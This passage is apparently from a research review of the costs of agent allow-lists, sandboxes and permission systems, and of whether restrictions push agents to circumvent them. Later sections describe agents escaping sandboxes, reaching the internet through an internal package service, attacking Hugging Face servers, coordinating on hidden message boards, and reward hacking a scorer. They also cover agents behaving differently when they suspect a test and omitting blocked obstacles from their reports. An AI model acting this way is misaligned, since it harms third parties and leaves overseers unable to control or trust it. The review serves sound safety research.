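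In another set of runs, Kim and colleagues added an imaginary approver who never made a mistake. The standard sandbox's completion rate stayed at 76.5% of the office tasks, because the approver could refuse an action but couldn't extend the list. Their own system tracks where information came from and asks for permission when an action might leak or corrupt something. It completed 58.8% of the office tasks without an approver and 88.2% with the perfect one, who had to answer about one request per completed task. How much capability a restriction removes therefore depends largely on whether someone can grant an exception while the agent is working.

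### Why the same restriction costs one job more than another

Smaller experiments from 2026 found losses ranging from almost nothing to half of all tasks, and differences in the tasks explain most of that range. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) ran a small local model in a sandbox with no network. It completed 6 of 8 harmless attempts in one group of tasks and 12 of 24 in another. Every failed attempt required an upload. The second group had twice the failure rate only because it had twice the proportion of uploads, so the rate depends as much on the researchers' choice of tasks as on the sandbox.

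Some losses come from configuration errors. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design with an allow-list at the gate and a sandbox behind it, and reports that the agent completed 48 of 54 harmless tasks. The other six failed because the gate's list included a temporary folder that the sandbox didn't let the agent change. Making the two layers agree would recover those tasks without allowing anything the designers meant to forbid.

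*SkillGuard* (2026) tested a system that by default blocks anything an agent's add-on packages haven't been cleared to do. The system lowered the success rate from 87.1% to 80.6% over 124 runs. The entire drop came from Codex, while Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI did as well as before.

An allow-list can be very short without making an agent much less capable. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) removed the usual tools from Claude Code and Codex and left only one that runs code. Success stayed within three points of the original, and the change in cost ranged from a 24.6% saving to a 14.4% increase that could have been chance. Running code lets an agent read, search and edit files, which is most of what the removed tools did, so the restriction took away little capability and added hardly any protection.

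Closing the network affects some kinds of work much more than others, and some of the resulting drop in scores may not reflect lost ability. In early runs of Liu and Han's experiment, agents had web access, and 71% of the attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix for the bug they were supposed to repair. The researchers discarded those runs and disconnected the agents. An agent may therefore score worse without the network because it can no longer look up the answer. Both larger studies allowed access to GitHub, where those fixes were published, so the loss of that shortcut probably explains little of the drop in their scores.

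Web access can matter less than expected on harder problems. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Max on 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical science. The model solved five with web access and five without. Web access raised the number of problems on which it made substantial partial progress from 59 to 68, but the same model reached 68 without web access in a different harness. For this kind of work, a company could block network access and make up for the loss by choosing a better harness, but a harness can't replace network access for an agent that has to book meetings or send reports.

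## Whether lists fitted to the task cost less

Boundary-Bench applied the same list to every task, so an agent couldn't reach an unlisted website when a task required it, yet could still reach 205 domains when a task required none. Companies often set up their agents similarly. Noyan observes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that a business typically grants an agent's credentials once, so during every task the agent has every tool its role might need.

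Shi, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Progent* that no single policy can suit all of an agent's work, because a policy broad enough for every task lets attacks through, while one narrow enough for a single task blocks the others. If they are right, much of the lost usefulness comes from coarse lists, and writing a list for each task should recover it and improve security. But whoever writes that list has to know what the task will need before the agent starts. If that is often impossible, narrower lists will block more legitimate work, and the loss is inherent in listing permissions in advance.

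### From one request to a set of rules

Progent, which Shi and colleagues built at Berkeley and two other universities, uses a model to write the list. The model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, then writes rules for which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. An ordinary program then checks every call against the rules and blocks any they don't allow.

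Suppose an employee at a company of 200 people asks an agent to "find a room for Thursday's budget meeting and tell everyone invited where it is". The list might develop like this:

| What the system knows | What the agent may do | Kind of change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the request | read Thursday's calendar, book a room for Thursday, message any colleague | first list |
| The meeting is at 2 pm and has four invitees | read Thursday's calendar, book a room for Thursday at 2 pm, message those four people | narrowing |
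| The only free room requires a form for the facilities desk | all of the above, and send that form | expansion |

The first list says nothing about payroll files or outside email addresses, so the harness would refuse both, although nobody thought to forbid them.

Progent treats narrowings and expansions differently. A policy change is a narrowing if the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows. Any other change is an expansion. Cutting a list of 200 possible recipients to four of them is a narrowing. Replacing one of those four with another colleague is an expansion, even though the list stays the same length.

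A logic solver makes this comparison, so the result doesn't depend on a model's opinion. Changes that narrow the agent's permissions take effect automatically, while changes that expand them need approval. The approver can be a person, a set of fixed rules, or a setting that always agrees or always refuses. If hidden instructions in the calendar entry trick the model into proposing a rule that allows emailing outsiders, that rule also counts as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it. If the approver also refuses the facilities form, this blocks legitimate work, and the agent has to find another room or report back.

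*PAuth*, from Microsoft Research, takes the idea further. Submitting a task authorises only the operations it needs, and the online services themselves check that each call belongs to the task.

### What the developers measured

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with planted attacks. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. When there was no attack, agents completed as many tasks with Progent as without it, or slightly fewer. The May 2026 version of the paper shows task completion rates only in charts and gives no figure for the extra time or model fees. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a person who had to approve expansions would have had few to review.

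The 1.0% figure comes from runs in which the approver accepted every expansion. The first list, left unchanged, cut the attack success rate to 2.5%, so on this benchmark the model could work out most of a good list from the request alone. Shi and colleagues also let the agents use harmless read-only tools on every task, so the fitted rules mainly restricted actions with consequences. This is probably part of the reason the loss in usefulness was small.

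Developers of other systems report similarly low costs:

| System | Test | Finished work | Measured overhead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniScope | synthetic requests for ten real applications | not among its measures | 1–7% more time; users confirm 18–60% of the time |
| Brown University prototype | three recorded coding sessions | all three wanted sessions allowed | not measured |
| Risk-aware gating | 182 synthetic office tasks | 100% with and without the gate | about 17% more tokens (units of text a model processes) than the same filter without the gate |

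*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the permission bundles that services such as Gmail already define, and calculates the smallest combination that covers the agent's plan rather than letting a model choose. The user then approves anything not already granted. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, how often users had to confirm permissions varied with the type of user. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to choose the bundles instead, commercial models found the smallest combination 70–83% of the time and open models only 20–34%.

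A task may also have more than one smallest combination of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) shows that two permissions can each be just enough for a task although neither includes the other. If one permission covers mail and contacts, and another covers mail and the calendar, an agent that needs only mail gets extra access either way, and someone has to decide which extra access is less dangerous.

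Adam and colleagues at Brown University built a prototype that changes its policy with each tool call. They compared it with a fixed sandbox on three coding sessions. Each session had a version the user wanted and a version with an unwanted side effect. The fixed sandbox allowed two of the three wanted versions and stopped one of the three unwanted ones. It blocked a settings-file change that the user had explicitly requested, because its policy always protects such files. The prototype got all six right. But the researchers supplied the correct policy for every call, so the comparison tested enforcing a well-fitted list, not writing one. They call the results preliminary.

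### A filter that hides risky tools

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) describes a filter that looks for a route from the current state to the goal and shows the model only the tools for the next step. The filter hides a risky tool until a trusted step has authorised it, for instance by confirming an email's recipient.

The filter scores each possible route and picks the lowest score:

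score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A read-only step has a risk of 0, a reversible change 1, and an irreversible action 4. The operator sets λ, the weight the filter gives to risk. Suppose a safe route takes four read-only steps and a risky shortcut takes one irreversible step. With λ at 0.5, the safe route scores 4 and the shortcut scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the filter picks the shortcut. But nobody has authorised the risky tool, so the gate hides it and the task fails. With λ at 2, the shortcut scores 9 and the filter picks the safe route.

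In the experiment, setting λ to 2 blocked no legitimate work. At 0.5, half the tasks that needed an authorised risky action failed because the filter never showed the necessary tool, and overall completion fell to 89%. An operator who lowered λ to make the agent more useful would not expect the looser setting to block more work.

These tasks were easy, since agents with every tool visible also completed all of them. The researchers also labelled each of the 100 tools by hand with what it requires, what it produces and how risky it is. A company would have to label its own tools and keep the labels accurate as the tools change.

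### Tasks that change along the way

CaMeL writes a program for the whole task from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside material. It then runs the program and tracks where each piece of information came from. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, credit it with almost no successful attacks and high completion on AgentDojo. (Shi and colleagues, whose system competes with it, say that CaMeL reduces usefulness and requires changes to the agent's internal design.)

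Li and colleagues think AgentDojo makes defences of this type look better than they are, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after it has started. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark, AgentDyn, require this. For example, a bank may email the user a one-time code and ask for it before approving a large payment, so an agent that set out to make a payment also has to read the user's inbox. AgentDyn's tasks also take more steps, with an average of 7.1 compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and involve more tools.

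The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. DRIFT, another defence that Li and colleagues tested, also plans its restrictions at the start but can later allow departures from the plan.

| Model | No defence | DRIFT | Progent | CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 30.0 | 6.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7 | 36.7 | 25.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7 | 1.7 | 15.0 | 0 |
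| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7 | 28.3 | 16.7 | 0 |

With Progent, Claude Sonnet 4.5's task completion rate fell by 55 points. The strictest policy in Boundary-Bench, a coarse one, lowered its agents' performance by an average of about 14 points. The tasks and models differ too much to compare the two results fairly, but narrower lists clearly don't always reduce performance less. A tightly fitted list leaves out the many extra permissions that a coarse list contains, some of which turn out to be useful when the plan changes.

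According to Li and colleagues, Progent had trouble assigning accurate permissions when there were many tools. Its errors accumulated over long tasks until it was blocking almost every useful tool. A simpler defence, which starts by removing tools that look irrelevant, failed for a similar reason and left Claude Sonnet 4.5 unable to complete any tasks.

How much security Progent added depended on the model. It reduced the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7% for GPT-4o, but only from 0.9% to 0.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which already resisted nearly all of these attacks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks were weak by the standard of recent models, so stronger attacks might have shown a larger benefit. Even so, 55 points is a very large loss in exchange for a reduction of less than one point.

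CaMeL fixes its plan in advance, so it can hardly succeed on a benchmark made up entirely of tasks whose plans have to change. Its scores of zero therefore overstate its weakness. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark study, left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn runs because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks.

Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because many had been stopping to ask. So, as in Boundary-Bench, the agents could not ask for permission. Li and colleagues may also have run Progent code that predates the May 2026 version.

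*AutoDojo* helps explain why AgentDyn is so hard for these systems. It classifies only 18 of the 60 requests as fully specified. Another 30 leave some detail of an action open, and 12 leave open which actions the agent should take. So for 42 of the 60 tasks, the request doesn't contain enough information to write an exact list at the start.

This probably explains most of the disagreement between the favourable and unfavourable results. A fitted list can be narrow without making the agent much less useful when the request describes the work completely. If the agent has to discover the work as it goes, the list has to grow too, and how much usefulness is lost depends on how well the system handles expansions.

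### A checker on every action

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found high costs in a different arrangement, in which a model checks each action against written rules. The agents handled airline bookings and retail orders. The rules required them, among other things, to verify a customer's identity and get explicit confirmation before making an irreversible change. An agent could revise a rejected action and try again.

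A task can end with the right booking even though the agent broke a rule on the way, so Sah and colleagues divide the success rate into two parts:

success rate = safe success rate + unsafe success rate

If agents reach the right result for 30 of 100 customers but break a rule in 27 of those cases, the success rate is 30% and the safe success rate is 3%. Sah and colleagues found a safe success rate below 5% in most of the settings they tested, although the checker blocked rule-breaking actions in up to 94% of attempts. After a block, agents went on to succeed in at most 21% of attempts, and almost never in the harder retail tasks. Setups with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as those without, which is the "tax" in the paper's title.

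These results are weak evidence about today's strongest agents. The two models were small, with about 20 billion and 9 billion parameters, and the same model acted as both agent and checker. After the checker rejected three attempts, the harness let the last proposal through anyway. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that nobody has independently replicated the finding and rates its certainty as very low.

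Task length also affects completion rates when there is no checker. In AgentDyn, GPT-4o under attack and with no defense completed every two-step task but only 23.6% of tasks with more than ten steps.

If the result holds for stronger models, it is at least as strong an argument against judging each action separately as against lists. The survey concludes that a policy should cover the agent's whole plan, because a check on single actions can miss their combined effect. A list derived from the task comes closer to covering the whole plan than a checker that sees one action at a time.

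### Who writes the narrower list

Both the developers and their critics accept that somebody has to write the fitted list and may get it wrong. Zhu and colleagues point out that writing such policies takes security expertise, and that policies written in advance adapt poorly to changing tasks. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly argues that the guarantees of an earlier version of Progent are only as good as its policies, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. Models are faster than people, but MiniScope's comparison shows that they often choose more access than necessary. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can also end up with too much access if a request is ambiguous or a user approves the wrong expansion.

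One way to limit such mistakes is to set a ceiling on the agent's permissions. Noyan proposes setting limits by role, choosing a narrower set of permissions within them for each task, and banning certain combinations. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding harness that sets a ceiling for the whole task, including any helper agents, before the agent reads any of the project's files. Text in the files therefore can't influence the ceiling, even when it is a legitimate instruction.

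Users also change their minds. Suppose the employee who wanted a room now says, "Make it Friday, and invite the auditors." The agent needs a different day's calendar and permission to email people outside the company. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a safe option, which is to clear the agent's working memory and derive a new list from the new request. But the agent then loses what it has learned and may have to repeat work. If it keeps its memory, untrusted text it has already read may influence the model that writes the new list. Christodorescu and colleagues treat this as an open research problem.

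### Counting false denials

Surapani and colleagues want evaluations of these systems to report more than the number of attacks prevented. Their list includes false denials (refusals of something the task legitimately needed), the burden on users, added delay, whether the system works with other software, and whether it preserves the audit record.

A low rate of false denials per call can still affect many tasks. If a system wrongly refuses 2% of necessary calls, and its errors are independent, about 13% of tasks with seven necessary calls will meet at least one false denial (1 − 0.98⁷), as will about 33% of tasks with twenty. Some of those tasks will still succeed, because the agent can find another permitted route or ask for an exception. An evaluation should therefore report both how many necessary calls the system refused and how many tasks failed as a result. Iyer and Suresh Babu come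 closest to this, separately counting tasks that failed because the filter withheld a necessary tool.

Studies also need to report false denials together with the burden on users, since a system can avoid nearly all false denials by asking the user about everything. The published figures for this burden are hard to compare because Progent's 6% is a share of policy updates, while MiniScope's 18–60% is how often simulated users had to confirm a permission. In the workplace studies, employees who waited months for access were also making exception requests, and counting those requests alone would have shown very little about how much the delay harmed them.

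## Whether restriction drives agents to circumvention: the experiments

A false denial leaves an agent with a legitimate task and no direct way to finish it. The agents in Boundary-Bench looked for workarounds, mostly ones their policy permitted. Critics of strict lists also need evidence that a restriction makes agents produce harmful results they otherwise wouldn't.

### What would count as proof

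To test whether restriction drives circumvention, researchers would have to give the same agent the same task with and without the restriction, make the rule clear to it, and count permitted alternatives separately from circumventions. In an invented example, a company asks an agent 100 times for a report that draws on data from an unlisted website.

| What the agent does | Runs without the list | Runs with the list |
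| --- | --- | --- |
| Opens the website directly | 90 | 0 |
| Finds the data on a listed site (permitted reroute) | 10 | 70 |
| Stops and asks | 0 | 22 |
| Reaches the website some other way (circumvention) | 0 | 6 |
| Uses a colleague's login without permission (circumvention) | 0 | 2 |

With the allow-list, the agent finds a workaround in 78 of 100 runs, but 70 of those workarounds are harmless, and the list cuts use of the website from 90 runs to 6. Only the two runs in which the agent used the colleague's login support the critics, because it never did this when the website was open. Whether the list is worth having depends on how the harm from those two runs compares with the harm the 84 prevented visits would have done.

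None of the experiments below has all these features, but each has some of them.

### When the weaker tool fails

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) tested whether agents choose a more powerful tool than the task needs. Each of its 544 scenarios offers three tools with limited privileges and three with broad ones, and any of the six can complete the task alone. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to change an employee's manager in the company's records. The limited tools make the change through the personnel system, with its usual checks and notifications. The broad tools skip those checks or change far more than one record.

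The agent has five turns. The first call to each limited tool returns a temporary error, such as a notice that the server is down for maintenance, and a second call succeeds. The broad tools always work. Yang and colleagues call a choice over-privileged if the agent uses a broad tool before trying every limited one.

Six of the eleven models made over-privileged choices in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 usually chose a broad tool only after repeated errors. It did so immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one limited tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

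Some models were especially likely to use tools that skip a validation or approval step. Qwen3.5-397B chose such tools in 45.7% of the scenarios that offered them, but it chose tools that affected more people or systems than necessary in only 13.1% of the scenarios that offered those. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely chose either kind.

The agents were not circumventing restrictions, since they had permission to use every tool and received error messages rather than denials. But they showed the habit that worries critics of strict lists, which is switching to a more powerful tool when they meet an obstacle. The results also count against long lists, because an agent given a broad tool "just in case" may use it the first time a server is down.

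In tests by Yang and colleagues, instructing the agent to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before escalating reduced over-privileged choices, but the effect weakened as errors accumulated. Training models to refuse harmful requests barely helped. In one small model, it cut the score for harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but over-privileged choices only from 68.8% to 62.5%. In another, over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

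The most effective remedy was to train the habit directly. Yang and colleagues showed three small Qwen models examples of good choices, then let them practise and scored each attempt:

| What the agent did | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Finished with limited tools only | 1 |
| Tried every limited tool first, but didn't finish with them alone | 0.3 |
| Used a broad tool before trying every limited one | −1 |
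| Anything else | 0.1 |

After this training, Qwen3-8B made over-privileged choices in 27.0% of scenarios, and a smaller model that reasons before it acts did so in 18.9%. The models kept at least 95% of their scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use. However, the practice scenarios had the same design as the test, including errors that disappear on the second call, so some of the improvement may come from learning that retrying works in this simulation. Retrying may help less in real use, where faults often last longer.

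### Showing agents how powerful each tool is

An agent may also choose a broad tool because it isn't told how powerful the tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the 544 scenarios on eight models with a label on each tool giving its class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They compared the label alone with the instruction alone, both together, and neither.

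Parkinson and colleagues also corrected a weakness in the original measure, which doesn't count an agent as over-privileged if it tries each limited tool once and then uses a broad one. Any of the limited tools would have worked on a second call. They added a count of the scenarios that an agent finished without any broad tool. The table shows the percentage of scenarios with an over-privileged choice before the slash and the percentage finished without a broad tool after it.

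| Model | Neither | Label | Instruction | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 / 11.8 | 48.0 / 14.0 | 21.3 / 24.4 | 6.8 / 31.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 / 18.8 | 19.1 / 21.5 | 9.9 / 39.5 | 2.9 / 51.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 / 50.9 | 2.4 / 52.4 | 1.5 / 68.9 | 0.0 / 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 / 11.9 | 1.1 / 14.7 | 0.7 / 30.0 | 0.9 / 20.0 |

The label halved Qwen3.5-397B's over-privileged choices, but the share of scenarios it finished without a broad tool rose by less than three percentage points. The model mostly tried the limited tools once and then used a broad one anyway. Adding the instruction helped much more, probably because it tells the agent to retry. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed more scenarios safely with the instruction alone than with both the instruction and the label.

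The content of the label mattered. Labels that gave a typical response time didn't reduce over-privileged choices on any of the eight models, and they increased such choices by 12.1 points on DeepSeek-v3.2. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers, two small models still improved nearly as much. This helps a company that can't label every tool perfectly, but it also suggests that agents will follow a wrong label.

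With neither the label nor the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of scenarios by any means. It usually tried each limited tool once, received three errors, then stopped and reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. The benchmark counts this as not completing the task, but except for not retrying, this behavior is close to what the owner of an allow-list would want.

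Parkinson and colleagues also ran three small models without any errors, which comes close to the comparison the critics need. Qwen3-8B used a broad tool in 8.1% of scenarios without errors, and made over-privileged choices in 56.6% when the limited tools failed at first. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 6.1% and 63.4%. The errors therefore caused most of the behaviour in these two models. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 12.9% with or without errors, but Yang and colleagues had measured 55.9% for that model on the same scenarios, so the results can depend heavily on the set-up. Nobody ran the error-free version on the larger models.

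Even this comparison is about technical faults rather than refusals. Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Denial to Detour* that agents looked for another route less often after a stated refusal than after a fault, though seven of the nine models still looked for one after a refusal in 3 to 30% of runs.

### Tasks with no permitted solution

In September 2026, Anthropic published tests in which the agent can't finish its task without breaking the rules. It designed them after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security exercises.

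One test is a simulated "capture the flag" exercise, in which the agent must find secret information on a target computer. Anthropic deliberately misconfigured it so that the only solution lies outside the stated limits. It counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Another test uses ordinary programming and data work that the agent can't complete without probing or breaking its simulated sandbox. The table shows five of the eight models.

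| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |

Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but even the best of the eight models took a severely harmful action in about one in eight runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most restrained model in both studies of tool privilege, yet it had the highest rate of attempts to cross the sandbox boundary. A model can apparently avoid powerful tools after a temporary fault and still try to cross a boundary when it can't finish the task inside it, so good behaviour on one kind of test is weak evidence of good behaviour on the other.

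In a third test, Anthropic recreated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight models carried it out. Anthropic had also deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encourage reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), and that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs. All the models were under the same restriction, so the difference came from training.

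Anthropic warns against taking the rates literally. An automated auditor ran the scenarios and tried to draw out misconduct, so a fixed test would probably produce lower rates. Nobody knows how often agents face situations like these in real work. The models took severely harmful actions only when they had concluded that the situation was at least partly fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it thought the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people or programs it met as actors or bots.

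The models were right that they were in a simulation, which makes their conduct harder to judge. Anthropic still finds it concerning, because a model that often can't tell a simulation from a real situation shouldn't act recklessly whenever it guesses that it is in a simulation.

These tests show what agents do when there is no permitted solution. Anthropic doesn't report runs of the same exercise with a permitted solution, so we can't tell how much of the misconduct came from the lack of one.

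### A lower rate from a model that suspects a test

*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic had a newer model that was less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled tests. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The 59% that Mythos 5 scored in September came from a different test.

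A twelvefold drop is a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also shows awareness of being tested more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), cites Anthropic's own measurements. An analysis of the model's internal workings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour tests, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that, in a British government test, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

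A test can understate the risk if the model suspects its conduct is being checked and acts more carefully than it would in real use. It can also overstate the risk if the model thinks nothing is real and treats the boundary as part of a puzzle, as Mythos 5 apparently did. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much these suspicions affect the results, or in which direction.

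A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model suspected a test in 43% of the sandbox scenarios and behaved perfectly in all of them. An overall misconduct rate of 3.1% would then mean a rate of 3.1 ÷ 0.57, or about 5.4%, in the other 57%. If it suspected a test in 96% of them, the rate in the remaining 4% could be as high as 3.1 ÷ 0.04, or about 78%. The 78% is almost certainly far too high, because a model can consider that something might be a test without changing its behaviour, but the 3.1% figure alone isn't enough to rule it out.

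### Blocks that agents don't mention

An agent that respects a restriction can also cause trouble by not mentioning it. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that these two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. The result covers obstacles in general, so it doesn't show that the models conceal policy denials.

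This matters to whoever maintains an allow-list, because an agent's report is one of the few ways to discover a missing entry. Suppose an agent writes, "I couldn't reach the supplier's price list, so I used last year's prices." The maintainer learns which address to add, and the user learns not to rely on the prices. If the agent leaves that sentence out, the address stays blocked and the user sends a quotation based on old prices.

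The harness can log every denial, but the log doesn't show which denials affected the result. Many entries may be automatic retries, as in Boundary-Bench, so a maintainer could read hundreds of lines and miss the one that mattered. If the agent doesn't report a denial, the user sees only a finished task and can't tell a permitted reroute from a circumvention.

### How much of this the restriction causes

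The experiments support part of the critics' case. Obstacles can push agents towards more powerful tools, and agents with no permitted solution sometimes break the rules. But few studies vary how strict the allow-list is while keeping the task the same. Boundary-Bench did this, but it did not tell its agents about the policy. The studies of tool privilege kept the list the same and varied the faults, the instructions or the labels.

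In a test that came closer to isolating the effect of a prohibition, Anthropic found that a clearer prohibition led to less circumvention. It replayed one of the incidents from a point just before Claude Opus 4.7 turned to a real company's system. With the record unchanged, the model accessed that system in about 69% of replays. When Anthropic added a notice from the system that access was not permitted, this fell to about 23%, and most of the remaining access was reading. A more forceful note in the user's turn stopped the access completely.

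But the effect can wear off. In similar replays, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three turns since then. Without a reminder it never stopped. A rule given at the start of a long session may therefore have little influence by the end, which is a good reason to enforce it outside the model.

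In these replays, Anthropic found that when auto mode's judge blocked an action, Mythos 5 often tried a similar one and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company. Anthropic describes this testing as limited, but it suggests that whether an agent keeps trying after a block can depend on the model.

Training probably explains much of this difference. Anthropic had developed practice tasks with a legitimate obstacle, in which it rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. Employees found the version without them much more usable, so Anthropic released it, a decision it now considers a mistake. Comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of the tasks, because Anthropic had also penalised the released version for asking unnecessary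 questions. A later experiment measured biased reasoning, meaning interpreting the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, on a ten-point scale where lower is better. A version with a wider range of alignment training scored 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

The evidence therefore doesn't show that a stricter list makes an agent more inclined to break rules. A stricter list could still lead to more circumvention by making more tasks impossible to complete within the rules. In Boundary-Bench, 7 of the 89 tasks had no known compliant solution under the strictest policy. At that rate, about 79 of every 1,000 tasks would have none. An agent that broke the rules in 39% of those would produce about 31 circumventions per 1,000 tasks, and one that did so in 3.1% would produce two or three. These rates come from artificial tests of a weakened sandbox, so they can't predict rates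 in a real company. But they suggest that the choice of model could matter as much as the length of the list. A sound sandbox would stop some of the attempts whatever the model or list.

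## Whether restriction drives agents to circumvention: the recorded incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against real people or companies outside the test. OpenAI had cut its agents off from the internet. Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access, but they did. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. If restriction drives agents to misbehave, AISI's agents should have caused the least trouble.

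### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's main account. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and use flaws in software. Its test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring the agent to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of secret text as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without internet access and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The one connection it allowed them was to an internal service called Artifactory, from which they could install software packages.

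Artifactory had internet access because it had to fetch the packages. The agents found ways to contact other sites through it and to leave one another messages on it. They then looked for help with the test on outside services, including Hugging Face, which they thought might hold solutions or information about the scoring. In a longer technical report, OpenAI says that between 11 and 13 July agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

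OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. In late May, during training, an internal team saw an agent using a message board of this kind and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. The people leading the response didn't grasp what the messages meant, and testing resumed. The agents had a new message board about a day later. On 19 July a security alert flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory's credentials, and the next day OpenAI connected it with a break-in that Hugging Face had already made public.

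OpenAI then shut down the research model behind most of the activity and removed Artifactory from the test environment. It is also making the allow-list that agents got past even stricter, by limiting outbound connections to a tightly controlled set of approved destinations. It monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing, and staff have to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken.

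### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI names four patterns that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

The best figures concern persistence. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been answered correctly by any model. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If the 93% counts each task once, the agents discussed at most about 213 tasks (198 ÷ 0.93), including at most about 15 of the other 700.

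The 93% reflects how long agents ran as well as how difficult their tasks were, so it doesn't show that impossible tasks caused the incident. An agent stops when it solves its task, so one with an unsolvable task keeps running until its budget runs out. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed more reasoning. The published figures don't separate the effects of time and difficulty.

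Impossible tasks also don't explain why agents that already had the right answer went on attacking. Many had worked out the secret text by cheating, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it. But some agents had read the ExploitGym paper and so expected a second check on whether they had used the intended flaw. The agents spent days breaking into other people's systems, largely to learn how to fool this check, which OpenAI's version didn't include.

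That looks much more like reward hacking than a reaction to the network rule. The tasks didn't need the internet, so allowing access wouldn't have made any impossible task possible. It would have let the agents look up information about the scoring without breaking out first.

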